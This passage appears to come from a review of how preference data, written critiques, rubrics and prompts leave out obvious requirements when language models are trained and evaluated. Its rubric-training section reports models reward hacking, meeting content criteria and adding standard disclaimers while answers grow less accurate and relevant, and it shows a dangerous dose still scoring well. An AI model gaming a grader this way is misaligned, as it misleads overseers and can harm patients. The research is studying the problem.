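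In an online study, 36 people judged mushrooms using scoring rules the researchers gave them. Reward models trained on choices plus reasons needed fewer comparisons than those trained on choices alone, especially when only a few features mattered. People who described the important features didn't take significantly longer than those who only made choices, but with 12 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The participants also knew the scoring rule, while a real judge may have to work out why one answer seems better.

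The assumption about unmentioned features is risky if judges leave out the obvious. Somebody who picks one of two edible mushrooms for its flavour won't add that it isn't poisonous. Peng and colleagues considered giving unmentioned features any possible value, but this could create a training pair in which a tasty poisonous mushroom is preferred. They chose a more cautious version that only swaps values between the two mushrooms, so both still meet any requirement they met before. This is harder with text because, as they note, the toxicity of two answers can't easily be swapped.

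Another approach has the system decide what to ask about. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot learning to carry coffee from a person's demonstrations. The person may carefully keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it gets to people. The robot estimates which features it learned poorly from the demonstrations, asks the person to compare two movements that differ in those features, and tells them what to look at. In simulation, targeting the questions improved on standard methods by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each helped, and combining them helped more. The method needs a list of candidate features, so it can't ask about a requirement that isn't on the list.

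### Stating the context

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) report in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that judges agree with each other only about 65% of the time on typical comparisons. This is partly because the better answer often depends on who is asking and why. They built a dataset in which each pair of answers comes with two contexts that reverse the preference. In one example, a pupil needs an essay on pineapple pizza for either a nutrition class or a business competition.

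Without the context, every model scored about 50%, as the design guarantees. When the context was a short criterion, GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.1%, and a much smaller model trained on such pairs scored 98.5%. When the context was a description of the user's situation, from which a model has to infer the criterion, GPT-4 Turbo scored 74.8% and the smaller model 96.2%. GPT-4 Turbo had also written the data, and the researchers aimed for clear-cut cases, so real preferences are probably harder to predict.

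Models also sometimes ignored the context. One reward model matched people's ordinary preferences on 77.1% of a set of real chatbot comparisons. It still matched those preferences on 71.9% of the comparisons when instructed to give bad answers higher ratings.

The main difficulty is finding the right context. On the same real comparisons, the specially trained model scored 77.2% without context and 78.1% when GPT-4 inferred a context from the question and answers. It scored 90.9% when GPT-4 was also shown which answer had won, but that reveals part of the solution. A written context can also leave things out. For example, a description of the nutrition class is unlikely to mention that the essay should be in English.

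### Pairs that differ in one thing

Developers can also construct the pairs that ordinary data lack, most simply for use as a test. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) has a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, while keeping the length about the same. It then compares reward models' choices with human judgements on 100 such pairs per feature. *DynaCF* (2026) instead strips an answer of its formatting, wordiness or tone and measures how much its lead over the rejected answer changes.

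*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) generates training pairs that differ mainly in one feature that ought to matter. The paper notes that rewriting an answer can change other features by accident. An answer made more accurate may also become longer, which would bring back the original ambiguity. It therefore adds pairs in which both answers are matched with an unrelated question, and labels them as ties, because having more bullet points shouldn't make an answer win when neither is relevant.

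All this requires knowing which features to vary. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that wordiness and formatting habits are easier to detect and correct than flattery, which often falls outside the criteria developers think to give annotators. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates part of the search. It generates explanations of a reward model's choices, keeps those that seem unrelated to quality, and adds the features they describe to rejected answers. It then trains the model to still rank these answers below the preferred ones. This can find features that the model wrongly rewards, but a requirement it has never learned to reward is less likely to appear in explanations of its choices.

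### Can the pretrained model fill the gap?

Perhaps none of this matters much for obvious requirements, because the chatbot already meets them. For example, a pretrained language model's training data contains many questions followed by answers in the same language. Training against a reward model usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, so behaviours that the comparisons never tested may survive even if they don't affect the reward model's scores.

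Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward offers some indirect support. It did not measure grammar, relevance or accuracy, but when training included the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, simulated judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on all three datasets. Without the penalty, the win rate fell from 64% to 51% on RLCD and from 56% to 53% on WebGPT, and hardly changed on Stack. Staying close to the starting model apparently preserved qualities that the reward left out.

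Pretraining offers much less protection when the choices contradict a requirement. The reward model that picked the safe answer in 8.9% of tests also started from a pretrained language model, but training on LMArena's comparisons pushed it far below chance.

More direct evidence comes from prompts instead of preference data. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested whether models follow requirements that a developer leaves out of the instructions. In 41.1% of cases, such as opening with a summary or avoiding special characters, they did so more than 98% of the time. The stronger models of the time did better, and current ones may do better still. But a model that met an unstated requirement under one prompt could miss it under another. Switching to a newer version of a model also worsened performance on unstated requirements almost twice as often as on stated ones.

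## Written critiques, rubrics and instructions that omit the obvious

Preference data usually leave out the judge's reasons, so a natural remedy is to have people write down what they want, either before a model acts, in an instruction or a rubric, or afterwards, in a critique of its answer. This helps, but what they write is still incomplete. Caption writers mostly added the kinds of detail that the designers of their instructions had thought to name, and rubrics have the same limit. People writing critiques also fail to notice many flaws.

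### The unbroken vase

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot whose owner, Alice, asks it to go to a purple door. A vase stands in the way. Alice forgets to tell the robot not to break it, because people rarely think to ask for something that is already the case. A robot that pursues only the stated goal walks straight into the vase and breaks it.

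Their remedy uses evidence in the room itself. Alice has been moving around there, the vase breaks easily, and it is still intact, so she has probably been avoiding it. The algorithm makes this inference in four steps:

1. It represents Alice's possible preferences as weights on features of the room, such as the number of broken vases.
2. It assumes that Alice nearly always picks the best action when the choice matters a lot to her, and acts almost at random when it doesn't.
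3. For each set of preferences, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that would have left the room as it is now.
4. It chooses the preferences that make the present room most probable, allowing for a prior, and combines them with the stated goal.

Suppose Alice can cross the room by two equally short routes, one of which goes through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, it survives each crossing with probability 0.5. If she does care, it survives with probability 0.99. If we start with even odds that she cares, seeing the vase intact after one crossing raises the probability to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.5) = 66%. If it is still intact after ten crossings, the probability is 99.9%. But if the vase stands in a corner where she never walks, it survives whether or not she cares, and the probability stays at 50%.

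Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in small simulated rooms. The robot avoided the vase, and in another room it inferred from a basket of apples that it should pick more. When the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken, the robot broke it. When the researchers didn't tell the robot where Alice had started, it avoided this vase too, because it then considered routes that would have taken her past it.

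The method needs a complete model of how actions change the room, and a list of features that already includes broken vases. Somebody still has to think of vases, even if nobody has to say that breaking them is bad. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) replaces the hand-written list with features learned by a neural network, but concludes that information from the environment can't completely replace other supervision. Some preferences also leave no trace, because people never had to act on them. Shah and colleagues point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but didn't put it there.

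### Flaws that reviewers miss

A reviewer writes a critique after seeing the answer, so they have to notice the mistakes in it rather than anticipate every possible one.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, measured how often people point out flaws in summaries. The researchers asked writers to summarise some aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to plant a flaw that would be hard to detect. Other people then wrote as many criticisms as they could, either alone or with eight criticisms from a model to accept, edit or ignore. The researchers repeated the test with summaries written by the model.

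| | People alone | People with model critiques |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per summary with a planted flaw | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of those criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Model-written summaries in which the reviewer found a fault | 54% | 78% |

The first two percentages each have a standard error of five points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The model's individual criticisms were helpful less often than people's, so it contributed by pointing out things that reviewers had missed.

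With detection rates this low, a reviewer's silence is weak evidence that an answer is sound. Suppose half of all summaries contain a flaw as subtle as these, and reviewers never raise false alarms. If an unaided reviewer finds no fault, the probability of a flaw falls only from 50% to 42%. If a reviewer with the model's help finds none, it falls to 35%.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, ran a similar test on code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, and other contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes reviewing each one. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques, and ChatGPT, which lacked that training, both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. Teams of people and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.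 On natural bugs, which a person had already caught once, other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of unaided people 63% of the time, and the teams' critiques 60% of the time.

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, people who rechecked the answer using its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. A second person without a critique rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. Part of the gap is due to selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem.

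### Oversight or choice?

Most of these omissions aren't reporting bias, because someone who doesn't notice a planted flaw hasn't judged it too obvious to mention. McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons why contractors caught fewer bugs than models. In order of importance, the contractors wrote shorter reviews, lacked knowledge of particular programming libraries, and faced bugs that were hard to spot. The last two are reasons for failing to notice a bug.

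Shorter reviews are harder to classify because the reviewer may have stopped looking, or may have seen other problems and thought them too small to write down. In the summary experiment, the model's help increased minor criticisms the most, and many of these concerned something the summary had left out. Accepting a criticism with a click takes less effort than writing one, so some reviewers may have already noticed these faults but not bothered to report them. Asking reviewers afterwards whether they had seen each fault would help show which had happened, as with the writer who left out a bicycle.

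Models can also leave out flaws they detect. Saunders and colleagues found that their models could often tell that an answer was flawed but not name the flaw, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. Developers may even want a model to leave out some possible flaws. OpenAI, which now has a model review every proposed change to its internal code, prioritizes correct comments over finding every bug, because engineers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. Such a reviewer may have some evidence of a bug and still make no comment.

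### Training against a list

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 medical conversations, and 262 doctors wrote the rubrics for judging the answers. A criterion can earn points, for advising emergency care, say, or lose them, for recommending a dangerous drug. The usual score is

score = (sum of points for the criteria that apply) / (sum of all positive points),

with results below 0 or above 1 set to those limits.

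HealthBench uses rubrics for testing, but developers also use them for training. The model writes several answers to a question, a second model checks each answer against the criteria, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) did this for medicine and science, using rubrics that a stronger model wrote with the help of reference answers. The trained models improved on HealthBench and on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. GPQA-Diamond doesn't use rubrics, so the models hadn't just learned to write answers that a rubric's grader scores highly.

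A written criterion is easier to inspect and correct than the hidden preferences of a reward model, but a rubric score measures only the criteria the rubric lists.

### Full marks for a dangerous dose

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever, and a doctor writes four criteria for the answer. The first answer in the table is good. The second is identical except that the dose is a hundred times too high. The third gives only a suitable medicine and the right dose.

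| Criterion | Points | Good answer | Hundredfold dose | Right dose, little else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names a suitable medicine | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Suggests fluids | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lists signs that need a doctor | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends aspirin | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | 100% | 100% | 36% |
| **Score with 5 more points for a correct dose** | | 100% | 69% | 56% |

The doctor would reject the second answer, but may have thought a correct dose was too obvious to list, or may never have imagined such an error. Adding a criterion for the dose lowers the dangerous answer's score to 69%, which is still higher than the score of the short, safe one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of adding up points, since a model can make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical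 reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends capping the whole score when an answer fails a safety-critical criterion.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, give a real example of a hundredfold dose that barely affects a rubric score. To test how common such cases are, they had a model insert a single medical error into otherwise unchanged answers, without reference to the criteria. On HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks, the score often stayed the same. Clinicians checked 117 of the altered answers and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

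In a separate test, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that check specific facts from a set of very detailed rubrics. For the hardest errors to detect, correct and incorrect answers then got the same score in 39% of cases, up from 3.6%. Detailed criteria therefore help a lot with the facts they cover. Criteria aimed at known types of error also improved detection, but someone had to specify those errors in advance, and the new criteria flagged some of the original answers too.

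### What training does to an incomplete rubric

An error that a rubric misses may be rare in ordinary answers, but training on the rubric's scores can make it common. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, even if it makes answers worse in ways the rubric doesn't measure.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates omissions in the rubric from errors by the grader. With a weak grader, the share of newly credited medical criteria that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The better grader thus removed much of the grading error, which made the rubric's omissions easier to see.

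The same three models then compared the answers the model gave before and after it was trained with the strong grader. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

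One likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and 8.6% for being correct or for avoiding something. Models wrote these rubrics, but the ones doctors wrote for HealthBench had a milder version of the same imbalance, at 76.1% and 22.5%. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that it is easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways it could go wrong. Caption writers have a similar reason not to list what is absent from a picture. After training, the model met 42.5% of the criteria that reward content, up from 27.6%, while its rate on the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

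*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can get some of this credit easily. If a criterion rewards advice to consult a doctor, the model can meet it by ending every answer with a standard disclaimer.

The evidence on the cause is only correlational, since nobody retrained the model with a more balanced rubric. The judges are also language models, which may have penalised length more than patients would. But the difference between the two kinds of judging is large, and it went in the same direction in all four main training runs.

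### Do people or models write better rubrics?

Doctors' time is expensive, so developers increasingly have models write the criteria. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual gap between human-written and model-written rubrics at 24.1 points on *RubricBench*, which tests how well rubrics pick the better of two answers.

*RubricBench* (2026) attributes the gap to implicit rules that experts apply and models don't infer. In one example, the user asks for code that will "handle all cases", which is impossible. The human rubric rewards honest code with a limited scope, while the model's rubric rewards code that only looks complete. The best automatic method, which started from general criteria that people had written, recovered 53.8% of the human criteria. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models captured the broad intent of human rubrics but missed the finer medical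 criteria. A few example rubrics helped only modestly, but examples chosen from similar questions brought the models' rubrics closer to the human ones. In *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety training for AI agents, people who revised model-written rubrics mostly made them stricter.

These comparisons use the human rubrics as the standard, so they can't show what people and models both leave out. People wrote HealthBench's rubrics, and Farrow and colleagues still found errors that didn't affect the score.

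Sun and colleagues reduced the gap to 0.3 points by extracting criteria from preference data and keeping those that best separate close candidates. This is a good way to choose between two answers, but it could make a rubric less safe to train against. As with reward models, the method can't learn a requirement that both answers in every pair meet, such as being in the right language. A model trained against the rubric could then switch languages without lowering its score.

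### Looking for the missing criterion

Several methods from 2026 search for gaps by letting a model exploit them. *Rubricon* (2026) has a model write an answer designed to satisfy the current rubric. A reviewer lists what that answer lacks, and another model turns the valid points into new criteria, but it must ignore points that matter only for the approach that answer took. The method should work well for missing content but seems less suited to errors in what the answer already contains, such as a wrong dose.

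*RubricArmor* (2026) also repairs rubrics before training, while *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the model's errors. Revising during training can address bad habits that no one could have predicted from the model's early answers. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step. This may prevent the model from adapting too closely to the grader, but it can't penalise a fault that isn't on the full list.

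All the methods that add criteria depend on a person or model recognising a fault when it appears. The experiments on critiques suggest that people will miss many of the subtler faults and should have a model's help when they look for them.

### How much to write down

If omissions cause these problems, developers could try to write down every requirement. *What Prompts Don't Say* tested this with 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, advising travellers and describing products. Models often meet unstated requirements, as the previous section described. In this test, they met 70.7% of unstated format requirements almost perfectly, but only 22.9% of those that apply in special circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather. A request to avoid the vase belongs with the latter because it matters only in rooms that have one.

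Developers weren't good at telling which requirements they needed to state. When researchers left out requirements taken from real developers' prompts, models still met 65.2% of them. What a model does by default can also change without warning. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to write skimmable text without being asked. A developer who relies on a default therefore has to keep testing it, particularly after an update.

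Models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains more of them. They followed a single requirement 98.7% of the time, but with 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, such as making a description easy to skim while also following other rules about its format. Models followed others less often for no obvious reason. These are 2024 models, and newer ones can probably follow longer lists, but better models won't resolve requirements that really conflict.

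Adding a requirement to a prompt is worthwhile if it improves the model's success on that requirement by more than it lowers success on the others combined. Suppose a prompt has ten requirements, and adding another lowers the model's success on each by half a percentage point, or five points in total. If the model already meets the new requirement 98% of the time, stating it can gain at most two points, so the prompt gets worse. If stating it raises the model's success from 20% to 90%, the gain is 70 points.

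*What Prompts Don't Say* automated this choice by searching for the best subset of requirements to state. Starting from prompts with 19 requirements, the search shortened them by 41–45% and raised the average success rate across all the requirements, stated or not, by 3.8 points. Most of the gain came from product descriptions, and travel advice improved by less than one point. Rewriting the prompts with feedback on each requirement raised the average slightly more, by 5.8 points, but hardly shortened them.

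An average like this treats every requirement as equally important. If a travel assistant forgets its opening summary in 2% of answers, that is a minor nuisance, but suggesting a dangerous activity just as often is a serious problem. The developer should state the safety requirement even if the model nearly always meets it by default and stating it makes some of the formatting worse.
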